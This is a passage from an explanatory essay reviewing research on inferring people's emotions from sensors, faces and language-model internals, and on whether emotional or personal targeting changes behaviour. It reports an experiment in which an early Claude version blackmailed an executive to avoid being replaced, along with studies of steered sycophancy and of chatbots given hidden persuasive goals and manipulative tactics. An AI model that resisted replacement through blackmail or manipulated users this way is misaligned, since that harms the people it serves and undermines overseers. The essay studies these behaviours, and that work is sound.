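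| What the model had to go on | Berlin, negative mood | St Louis, negative mood | St Louis, positive mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, with nothing about the person | 1.2% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| The person's own average, without sensors | 51.2% | 40.2% | 36.1% |
| Sensors and personal data together | 52.0% | 45.2% | 32.5% |

Nearly all of the models' predictive accuracy came from the person's average mood. The best models explained less than 2% of the remaining variation in negative mood in Berlin and about 8% in St Louis. Adding sensor data did not reliably improve predictions of positive mood.

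Even the 8% may be too high. Zhu and colleagues tried six time windows and two kinds of location data, then reported the combination that did best on the test data, which may have done so partly by chance. Their full model also used people's recent mood reports, which may account for some of the gain. They didn't run the same model without the sensor data to check. The links between particular behaviours and mood were also weak. People felt slightly worse after hours with more phone calls and slightly better after visiting a wider range of places, but no standardised coefficient reached 0.06, where 1 would be a very strong link.

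Sensors may be more useful than these results suggest. Zhu and colleagues' reliability estimate implies that roughly a third of the moment-to-moment variation in negative ratings was measurement error, which no model could predict. The sensors were also crude. A record of a ten-minute call doesn't include the words or tone of voice, and Zhu and colleagues suggest adding text messages and audio. *Low-Burden Digital Phenotyping of Affective Risk* (2026) links college students' use of positive emoji, their speech rate and their sleep to their mental health. But mental health changes more slowly than mood. Students who generally speak slowly might have worse mental health even if nobody's speech slows down during a bad hour, so this kind of link doesn't establish that speech rate or typing speed could be used to track someone's mood through the day.

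### New people and new years

A company that wants to infer its users' moods will rarely have two weeks of their mood ratings. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models on people who were not in the training data. They collected iPhone and Apple Watch data from 245 people with depression, trained the models on 195, and tested them on the other 50 using sensor data alone.

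The models did slightly better than chance on 12 of 15 questions about feelings and motivation. Given one moment when somebody reported at least slight sadness and another when somebody reported none, the best model picked the sad one 57.3% of the time. For happiness the figure was 50.8%, no better than chance, and the model also failed to detect loneliness. It did better with strong feelings, picking extreme sadness over none 71% of the time. Someone trying to exploit sadness would presumably be most interested in those extreme cases.

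Akre-Bhide and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which accuracy at predicting mood fell from 78.7% to 59.4% when the model had no previous data from the people being tested. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, examined this problem on a larger scale. They followed 497 students at an American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021, and many students took part in more than one year. Phones and Fitbits recorded location, calls, phone use, activity and sleep. The researchers then tested how well eighteen algorithms could identify whether a student had reported at least mild symptoms of depression, which change more slowly than mood.

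The researchers scored each algorithm by averaging its accuracy on students with symptoms and its accuracy on students without them, so guessing would give 50%. When the algorithms were trained on the first 80% of each student's data from one year and tested on the rest, the best scored 69.1%. The same algorithm scored 50.2% when trained on three of the years and tested on the fourth, and no algorithm scored above 54.7% in this test. When algorithms were trained on one year and tested on the same students' other years, the best scored 57.3%.

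Differences between people explain part of the fall. Xu and colleagues trained a simple model on 50 days of data from each of 705 people (counting a student again for each year of participation) and tested whether it could identify them from their data on other days. It was right 46.3% of the time, while guessing would be right about once in 700 attempts. Habits are so distinctive that a model can do well on familiar students by recognising them and predicting whatever they reported before, without learning how depression affects behaviour.

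In a Berlin study, Hammelrath and colleagues gave one model facts such as each patient's age and medication. This raised the variation it explained from 1% to 18% among patients in its training data, but among 24 new patients the model did worse than predicting the overall average. It had probably used age and medication mainly to identify the patients it was trained on.

Behaviour also differed between years, enough that a simple model could tell which of the four years a day's data came from with 91.1% accuracy. The 2020 data began just after the pandemic lockdown, and students took nearly half as many steps in 2020 and 2021 as in the two earlier years. Staying at home was associated with depression in every year, but a model trained on 2019 data to detect unusual amounts of time at home would have produced false alarms across campus in 2020. Some patterns held across the years, including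 a link between depression and both shorter sleep and more phone use at night, but they were weak.

A model fitted to one person can do better because it learns how that person usually feels and may learn what particular behaviours mean for them. A quiet evening at home, for example, could be restful for one person and lonely for another. The Berlin and St Louis results suggest that most of the improvement so far comes from estimating how people usually feel. A system that can identify who is usually unhappy can use this to choose whom to manipulate, but it needs to detect changes in mood to choose the right moment.

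### Faces

People read one another's faces all the time, and companies have sold software that tries to do the same. Microsoft once advertised a service that would score a face for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) made the main criticism of this approach in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They argue that a facial expression can reveal an emotion only if people reliably make it when they feel that emotion and rarely make it otherwise, and if this holds across different people and situations.

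In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the average correlation between an emotion and its expected facial expression was 0.31, ranging from 0.06 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. People made the expected expression in only 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35% for any emotion. They made it much more consistently when researchers asked them to pose, so software that learns from posed photographs may do well in tests and badly in everyday life.

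Less is known about how often these faces appear without the emotion, because most studies don't report it. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 119 judo winners, of whom only 25 produced the broad, eye-wrinkling smile that many researchers treat as a sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

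Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time, and scowls during 22% of their angry moments and 5% of their other moments. They are more than four times as likely to scowl when angry, but only about 19% of their scowls occur during anger, so software that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong about 81% of the time.

The review also found that interpretations of facial expressions do not always generalise across cultures. Westerners associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably interpreted it as a threat. Heart rate and sweating do not reliably identify emotions either, because no set of bodily changes consistently goes with a single emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance (which rises with sweating) can go up, go down or stay the same. Barrett and colleagues add that software was still poor at detecting facial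 movements in everyday photographs, though their figures come from a 2017 competition and the technology has surely improved since. Better detection would not help much if the movements are only weakly related to emotions.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* summarises a reply by Jessica Tracy of the University of British Columbia and other psychologists. They say most scientists already agree that faces convey meaning but don't match six emotions one to one. They think researchers should study the face together with the voice, head and body, which might distinguish an embarrassed smile from a happy one.

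*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes a study in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotional videos and reported at least 21 kinds of emotional experience, far more than the usual six. Facial movements had largely the same meaning in each culture, although many expressions were subtler in Japan. People's expressions varied partly because the same video made them feel different things. The link between faces and feelings may therefore look less reliable than it is when researchers assume that everyone felt the intended emotion.

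*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

The review argues strongly against software that reports anger whenever someone scowls. Its case against machine learning in general is weaker, since a model can combine many facial movements with the voice, the situation and the person's usual behaviour. But the best results from the video study concern average reactions across many people, so they don't establish that software can use a camera to identify how one particular viewer feels.

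### What the labels record

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, point out that researchers often confuse how accurately observers judge someone's feelings with how observers respond to that person's appearance. Machine learning can reproduce this confusion. Suppose an unhappy waiter smiles at a rude customer and five people label the photograph "happy". A model trained on their labels will learn to classify the waiter as happy, and a test using labels from similar people will count that answer as correct. Training on more photographs labelled this way would make the model better at predicting what observers think, but it would still misclassify the waiter's feelings.

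*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and language models can identify the emotions that writers say their social media posts express. In the study, 123 users submitted a total of 729 of their own posts, many with pictures, and marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or whether it was neutral. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. On average across the categories, 38% of the models' labels matched the writer's, and the models found 50% of the writer's labels. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines these two measures, was 0.40 for the models. It was 0.32 for human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for readers who differed from the writer in at least two of these.

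The language models dated from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But the test may also have been too easy, because people labelled the emotions they believed their own posts expressed, sometimes months after writing them. Someone who posted a cheerful holiday photograph on a miserable day could reasonably have labelled it as joy, and a model that predicted that label would have missed the misery.

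Asking people how they feel at that moment is better but still imperfect. Barrett and colleagues note that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, or lack the words to describe it. Bodily measurements can't settle such cases, because someone has to judge which emotion a measurement represents. The accuracy that researchers report is therefore always agreement with somebody's judgement.

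These problems limit how well researchers can measure a model's ability to predict emotions. They have less effect on a system trained on whether people keep using an app, because that training needs no emotion labels.

### What a weak signal is worth

A correlation of 0.3 is typical of the personality studies and close to the average for faces, but it is too weak to reveal much about one person, and a doctor should not rely on it. If predictions and true values both follow the usual bell curve, a model with this correlation will correctly predict whether someone is sadder than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

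Suppose a company wants to reach the saddest tenth of a million users. If it picks 100,000 people at random, about 10,000 will be in that group. If it picks the 100,000 with the highest predicted sadness, about 21,600 will. The company is still wrong about nearly four people in five, but it reaches more than twice as many of the people it wants. This improvement is useful when a message costs almost nothing to send and does little damage if it reaches the wrong person.

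Much of the benefit disappears when mistakes do harm. In the earlier example of the companion app, a guilt appeal kept lonely users but drove others away, so it helped retention only when sent to users with more than a 25% chance of being lonely. Suppose the app could detect loneliness in strangers as well as Akre-Bhide and colleagues detected sadness, although their models couldn't detect loneliness at all. If its scores followed bell curves, the app would retain the most users by sending the appeal to the 12% with the highest scores. About 28% of those users would be lonely. Out of a million users, the app would keep about 9,900 lonely people who would otherwise have left, and lose about 8,700 others. The net gain is roughly 1,200 people, compared with 60,000 if the app could identify lonely users perfectly. A large company might still want those 1,200, but they would make little difference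 to its business.

Hammelrath and colleagues hoped that a watch could detect a worsening mood and prompt the wearer to try a breathing exercise or some other brief help, but they concluded that their data had limited capacity for precise, automatic timing. An advertiser could use the same trigger to send a different message and might tolerate more errors. But the studies described here tested only prediction, and none used the predictions to decide what to send anyone. Researchers also chose the emotions to predict and, in most cases, supplied the labels. The results show that behaviour carries some information about how people feel, but a system trained for another purpose might not extract that information or use it.

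## What language models represent about emotions

Language models are a useful test of this because the first stage of their training, called pretraining, needs no emotion labels. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of fiction, news, forum posts and conversations. The compression argument implies that it would predict better if it represented how the writers and characters feel. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer, who phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one.

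Researchers can check whether this has happened by examining a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word in a text. The numbers for a word also reflect the words before it. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict a label such as "anger" from this activity, while the model stays fixed.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on language models' internal activity, using about 400,000 Reddit-style comments, each labelled as neutral or as one of six basic emotions. On the pretrained-only version of Qwen3-8B, the probe chose the right label 75.7% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. On the chat version, with messages in the usual chat format, it reached 80.6%. A model can also contain more information about emotions than its answers show. The smallest model they tested named the right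 emotion only 51% of the time when asked, but a probe was right 72% of the time.

The labels came from a larger Qwen model, which also wrote or rewrote about 40% of the comments. The probes therefore learned to predict that model's labels, which may not match what the Reddit users felt. A probe can also find information that the probed model never uses. To test this, researchers have to change the probed model's internal activity and see whether its output changes.

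### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its chat models. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had Claude write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its internal activity over each story, leaving out the opening words, where the emotion might not yet be apparent.

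The average for sad stories reflects sadness, but it also reflects everything that the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers removed the common part by subtraction:

vector for "sad" = average activity in sad stories − average activity across all the emotions

The vectors still contained some patterns unrelated to emotion, so the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions in which it varied, and removed those directions from every vector. Each resulting emotion vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. The "sad" vector, for example, is more active at points in a text where the model's activity lies further along it.

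The vectors were made from stories, so they might only detect words like "tears". To test this, the researchers wrote messages that describe a situation without naming the feeling, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning, and the matching vectors became active. They also varied the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Nothing else in the message changed, so the vectors must have depended on what the dose meant.

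The vectors also resemble psychologists' map of emotions by valence and arousal. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors differ most. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence. The second accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with their ratings of arousal. These correlations cover the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier study. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the resemblance surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might produce it too. The resemblance is good evidence that the vectors concern emotion, but little evidence of how well Claude can judge a particular person's feelings.

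van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two much smaller open models. At the best layer of each, the correlations with valence were 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal was harder to recover. Its correlation reached 0.45 with stories written by one of the models but never exceeded 0.21 with stories written by the other, so the method depends partly on who writes the stories.

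To test whether the vectors affect what Claude does, Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. They asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, the first change raises an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%, and the second lowers it from 50% to 15%. The vectors therefore influence Claude's choices, but these choices concerned Claude's own tasks, such as formatting data into tables, and not a user's feelings.

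Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions, whether or not Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that human fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and that the study found nothing comparable in Claude. They think the vectors are better described as representations of what emotion words mean. They may well be right, but such representations are enough for a system to model human emotions as statistical regularities.

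The constructionists' other objection, about averages, matters more here. Fear varies between people and occasions, but each vector is a single average of 1,200 stories. The "sad" vector may stay inactive when a sad person writes unusually cheerful messages.

### Whose emotion the vectors represent

An active "sad" vector could reflect the user's sadness or the sad tone of Claude's upcoming reply. To distinguish the two, Sofroniew and colleagues used eight user messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's. In one, a user cheerfully announces a plan to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. The researchers measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before the reply began.

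Measurements taken at the end of the user's message and just before the reply correlated at only 0.11. Whatever the user had expressed, the "loving" vector became much more active just before the reply. The later measurements also predicted the emotional content of the reply better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones. The model evidently does more than copy the user's emotion into its answer. The correlation of 0.11 would probably be higher in ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose messages for which they expected the emotions to differ.

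Even at the end of the user's message, the vectors can reflect something other than the user's mood. In another version of the Tylenol test, the user reports feeling great after taking 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. Yet the "terrified" vector becomes more active while Claude is still reading the message. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as an assessment of the situation. Such an assessment is useful for giving good advice, but a researcher who used it to infer the user's mood would get it wrong.

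Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) also describes the vectors as "local", meaning that they represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. If Claude writes a story in the middle of a conversation, they represent the character's emotions and may then return to Claude's own tone. They do not continuously track anyone's emotional state over minutes or hours.

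The researchers looked for such a record by training a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including in dialogues where the character was hiding it. The classifier identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they concluded it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

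The lack of a running record may not limit the model much. Language models can look back at earlier parts of a conversation whenever these help to predict the next word, so Claude could retrieve a sad remark from the start of a chat when it becomes relevant. The researchers also found a second, distinct set of vectors for the emotions of the other speaker, who is the user when Claude is writing a reply. A system would need this separation to comfort someone without sounding distressed itself, or to exploit their distress.

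### Models of the user

Language models infer more about people than their emotions. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate against the euro because it has inferred that the user is French. This inference is part of its user model, which is the information a system holds or infers about a particular person that affects its outputs.

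Choi and colleagues propose two tests for claims to have found a user model, a language model's internal representation of its user. What researchers read from the model's internal activity should match how the model then treats the user, and changing that representation should change the treatment. An earlier prototype gave ordinary users a dashboard that displayed a chat model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them correct those estimates.

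A language model's estimates of its users are easy to read when users describe themselves. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes for demographic characteristics reached 100% accuracy. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested similar probes on natural conversations, where people rarely state these characteristics. The probes' F1 score fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.39 and 0.43.

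Holmov and colleagues got better results by training on the model's own beliefs. They gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. They then learned to compress its internal activity from 4,096 numbers to 128 so that a second copy of the model, given those numbers but not the conversation, would give the same answers. Editing the numbers changed what the model believed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits changed 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change. Changing the model's belief about a user's intentions also changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

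The edits were not very precise, because they also changed 37% of the answers about other characteristics. The model's representations of users can also be wrong. Choi and colleagues trained a program to read a model's representation of real users' gender. The program's output matched the users' actual gender in 61% of cases and the gender implied by the model's behaviour in 73%.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and ended with a request for five films. Where the cues clearly changed the recommendations, larger differences in the models' internal activity generally went with larger changes in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the direction in that activity associated with a cue often reduced the cue's influence,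 in many cases more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. This is strong evidence that the models used their inferences about the user, but those inferences concerned race, gender and age, which change far less than moods do.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, come closest to showing the same thing for emotions. They had language models score how strongly the writer of each message was seeking emotional support, then trained probes to predict the scores from internal activity. In a large Llama model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the scores. Part of that variation was easy to predict, because the messages ranged from trivia questions, which people rarely ask for comfort, to accounts of painful conflicts. But the probes also worked within each type of message. Averaged over all nine assumptions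 studied, they distinguished high-scoring messages from low-scoring ones more than 80% of the time.

When Cheng and colleagues steered the models to strengthen the assumption that users wanted emotional support, along with related assumptions, the models generally validated users' feelings and views more. Weakening these assumptions had the opposite effect. The researchers caution that the directions they changed may reflect features of language that tend to accompany a need for support, or that some other hidden factor may be responsible. Still, the experiment makes it likely that a model's estimate of what someone needs emotionally affects how it treats them. The effect was sycophancy, or excessive agreement, which can please people without doing them any good.

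### How well models judge people's feelings

A model could use its estimates of people's emotions even if those estimates are poor. Researchers have tried to measure how well models estimate emotions using tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as what the person in a short scenario probably feels or how best to handle the situation. Zhang and Zhong cite several such efforts, including one by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro. High scores on published tests are hard to interpret because the models may have been trained on the questions and answers. A model could also do well by knowing what people conventionally say about feelings, without being able to tell what a particular user feels.

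Using labels that were never published with the text avoids the first problem. In the study of social media posts described earlier, language models matched the writers' own labels somewhat better than human readers did, though neither did well.

Models may also misjudge people who are talking to a machine, because they have learned mostly from people talking to one another. Cheng and colleagues showed people statements that implicitly sought validation. When participants imagined someone saying these things to another person, they thought the speaker mainly wanted comfort or reassurance in 94% of cases. When they imagined saying the same things to an AI system, they expected comfort or reassurance in 58% of cases. The models' scores for validation-seeking stayed high. If a model wrongly assumes that a user who only wants an answer is fragile, an attempt to exploit that fragility might annoy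 the user.

### What would count as manipulative use

A forum post, *Language Models Model Us*, argues that models which infer facts about their users are better able to deceive or manipulate them, since sustained deception requires a good model of the listener. This is plausible, but kindness requires one too. A model that detects despair in a message about an eviction notice can suggest somewhere to get help or sell the user an expensive loan. Choi and colleagues suggest asking whether a fully informed user would endorse the way the model adapted to them. The answer depends on how the model used its estimate of the user's emotions, which can't be determined from the estimate alone.

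In an Anthropic experiment, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, and steering with the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%. The researchers intended the steering to change the desperation of Claude's character, but the vector had also been active when the model read the executive's panicked emails, so the steering may have altered how it represented both of them. Blackmail exploits the victim's fear, but the experiment did not test whether the model chose it because it had recognised the executive's fear.

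A better experiment could borrow the design that Yan and colleagues used for films. Researchers would give a chat model the objective of keeping users talking, then prepare pairs of conversations that end with the same goodbye. In one conversation of each pair, the user would have inadvertently shown signs of loneliness. If the model sent guilt appeals mainly to the lonely users, the researchers would remove the direction that represents the user's loneliness while the model writes its reply, without changing the conversation. As a control, they would remove a random direction of the same size.

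If guilt appeals to lonely users became less common only when the model's estimate of loneliness was removed, the model must have been using that estimate to choose them. If the appeals continued, the model was probably relying on something else, such as a general tendency to reproach anyone who leaves. Repeating the test with a different objective, such as the user's wellbeing, would show whether the same estimate can lead the model to offer comfort instead.

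The removal would have to be precise. In the experiments by Holmov and colleagues, changing one belief about a user often changed others, and Yan and colleagues could remove one characteristic's influence without disturbing the rest only for some characteristics in some models. If removing the model's estimate of the user's loneliness also removed its estimate of their age, the result would be ambiguous. Judges who did not know which replies came from which condition would also have to decide whether the messages worked by weakening the user's reasoning. Even then, the experiment would show only how the model chooses its messages. To learn whether the guilt appeals keep lonely people talking, researchers would have to send them to real users.

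## Experiments on whether emotional and personal targeting changes what people do

Researchers can test whether a message changes behaviour by choosing at random who receives it. In large groups, the people who receive the message will be much like those who don't, so a later difference between them probably comes from the message. Researchers have tested social media feeds, adverts and chatbots this way, and many of the messages changed what people thought or did. Fewer experiments tested whether the change was larger because the system knew something about the person, and the main ones did not try to match messages to people's current moods.

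### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the emotional tone of some users' news feeds. According to Scientific American's *Facebook Emotions Are Contagious*, the researchers randomly selected 689,003 people who used the site in English. They removed positive posts from one group's feeds and negative posts from another's.

Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse.

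The effect was small. The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014) gives Kramer's estimate of one fewer emotional word per thousand over the following week. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes an effect size from the paper of d = 0.001, meaning that the averages of two groups differed by a thousandth of the usual spread between people. If the scores follow bell curves, a random person from the group with the higher average will outscore a random person from the other group 50.03% of the time. The researchers replied that across all of Facebook in early 2013, even this effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

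It is also unclear whether anyone's mood changed, because the researchers only counted words, and people can match their friends' tone without feeling any different. Someone whose feed is full of bad news might hold back a joke out of tact. Removing emotional posts also made people write less, so the altered feeds may have been duller.

In the experiment, everyone in a group got the same treatment, with no attempt to predict their emotional state. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a platform can shift emotions slightly, but it did not test whether choosing whom to target and when would shift them more.

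Many researchers and journalists were outraged because participants had consented only by accepting Facebook's standard terms of service, and no third party had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the experiment. The outcry may have made companies more reluctant to publish such experiments, but it doesn't stop companies from running them.

### Adverts matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether adverts work better when they suit the viewer's personality. The researchers ran three campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers picked ten Likes typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and ten typical of introverts, such as "Stargate", using a database that linked millions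 of people's Likes to their answers on a personality questionnaire.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Some women in each audience saw adverts written for extraverts, and others saw adverts written for introverts. Adverts that matched the audience's personality produced 238 purchases among 1.58 million women, while mismatched ones produced 152 among 1.55 million. Matching therefore raised the purchase rate by 54%, but this amounted to only one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks.

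The second campaign promoted a crossword app and matched its adverts to users' openness, the preference for novelty over convention. People were 1.31 times as likely to install the app after seeing a matching advert as after a mismatched one. Nearly all of the difference came from users low in openness, of whom 0.96% installed the app after the matching advert and 0.41% after the mismatched one. Among users high in openness, the matching advert did slightly worse, though that difference could easily have been chance.

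In the third campaign, the researchers rewrote an advert for a puzzle game whose players tended to be introverts. The company's usual text began "Ready? FIRE!" The new one asked, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Installations rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the new text may have been better for everyone. Matz and colleagues report that further analysis suggests this doesn't explain the whole difference. The new text also appeals to tiredness, a passing state, but the campaign did not identify who had had a hard day.

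Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that these designs could not separate the effect of the match from other influences. Braun and Schwartz (2021) explain that advertising platforms show each advert to the people they expect to respond to it, so two adverts in a supposedly random test can reach different kinds of people. Suppose that among introverted women, the platform showed the quiet advert mostly to frequent online shoppers and the lively one mostly to women who rarely buy online. The quiet advert would sell more even if the wording had no effect.

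Matz and colleagues adjusted their first two results for age, but a platform can use far more information to choose who sees an advert. In the crossword campaign, the matching advert reached 18,210 conventional users and the other reached only 8,926, a difference that looks large enough to cause concern. Random assignment probably didn't produce that split, though the cause could have been a harmless feature of how the platform sells advertising.

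We can't tell from the published figures whether the platform's algorithm caused the extra sales or only found women who were going to buy anyway, in which case nobody's behaviour changed. If it did cause them, it may have achieved by trial and error what the psychologists were trying to achieve with a theory of personality.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Language models make cleaner experiments possible because researchers control who talks to which model. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), is the largest test so far. It involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared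 their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message that the model had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

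Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The basic version, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, moved people by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two techniques did worse than the basic version: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences. Both depend heavily on understanding the other person. Either the models used these techniques badly, or understanding the listener was less persuasive than providing more facts.

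Training for persuasion also raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. The chat model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open models, this method added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 points. It also made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

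This method closely follows the decision rule described earlier, with the predicted change in opinion as the value of each reply. The second model received no emotion labels. It might have learned to recognise irritation or worry in people's messages if that helped its predictions, but the study did not examine this.

The successful methods all relied on information. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

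Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Giving people facts normally doesn't, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system built to be as persuasive as possible would make more than 22 factual claims in a short conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, and few people could check them all. It also seems to fit Klenk's idea of careless influence, since replies are chosen regardless of whether they give people a good reason to change their minds. The system Hackenburg and colleagues describe would move the average person by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1.

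### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Knowledge about individuals added much less. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, they gave the model each person's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the other two, they used this information and nine facts such as age, gender and party to train either the chat model or the model that chose its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, or about 5%, to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

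Other researchers have reported clearer gains. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested short messages about consumer products, health and politics that a language model had tailored to people's psychological profiles. Akbulut and colleagues report that these messages were significantly more persuasive than unpersonalised ones. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate controversial issues over several rounds. According to Shen and colleagues, models given a little demographic information were markedly more persuasive than human opponents.

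These results may differ because the studies used different information to personalise messages. Matz, Teeny and colleagues used psychological profiles, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used opinions and demographic facts. Knowing that someone loves novelty may help a writer appeal to them more than knowing their age helps a writer persuade them about rail subsidies.

The studies also made different comparisons. As Shen and colleagues describe it, Salvi and colleagues' result compares a model that has personal information with a human, so the model's advantage could come from the information or from its skill at debating. Testing personalisation requires comparing the same model with and without the information. Hackenburg and colleagues did this, but even their unpersonalised models were holding conversations. If someone says in the first minute that they oppose a tax because their mother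 runs a shop, the model can respond to that reason. Personal information collected beforehand then has less to add than it would for a short advert, whose writer gets no such reply.

That can't be the whole explanation, since a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts found mixed results from personalising short political messages. The subject probably matters too, and so does what the personalised message is compared with. If 10 people in a thousand buy after seeing a neutral advert, 11 after a matching one and 9 after a mismatched one, the matching advert does 22% better than the mismatched one but only 10% better than the neutral one. The first two campaigns by Matz and colleagues compared matching adverts with mismatched ones, which probably overstates the benefit of personalisation for a company that could send everyone the neutral version.

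As in the theoretical argument, information about a person helps only if it changes which message works best. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ only slightly in how they respond to political arguments, so tailoring a message to the person adds little. Responses to emotional appeals may vary more, as with the guilt appeal in the companion app example. But that example was invented, and the political experiments can't show whether real appeals work this way because they didn't measure mood.

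### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, using Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. One group discussed the choice with a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer the riskier fund, and was told not to deceive them. For a second group, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of using a chatbot.

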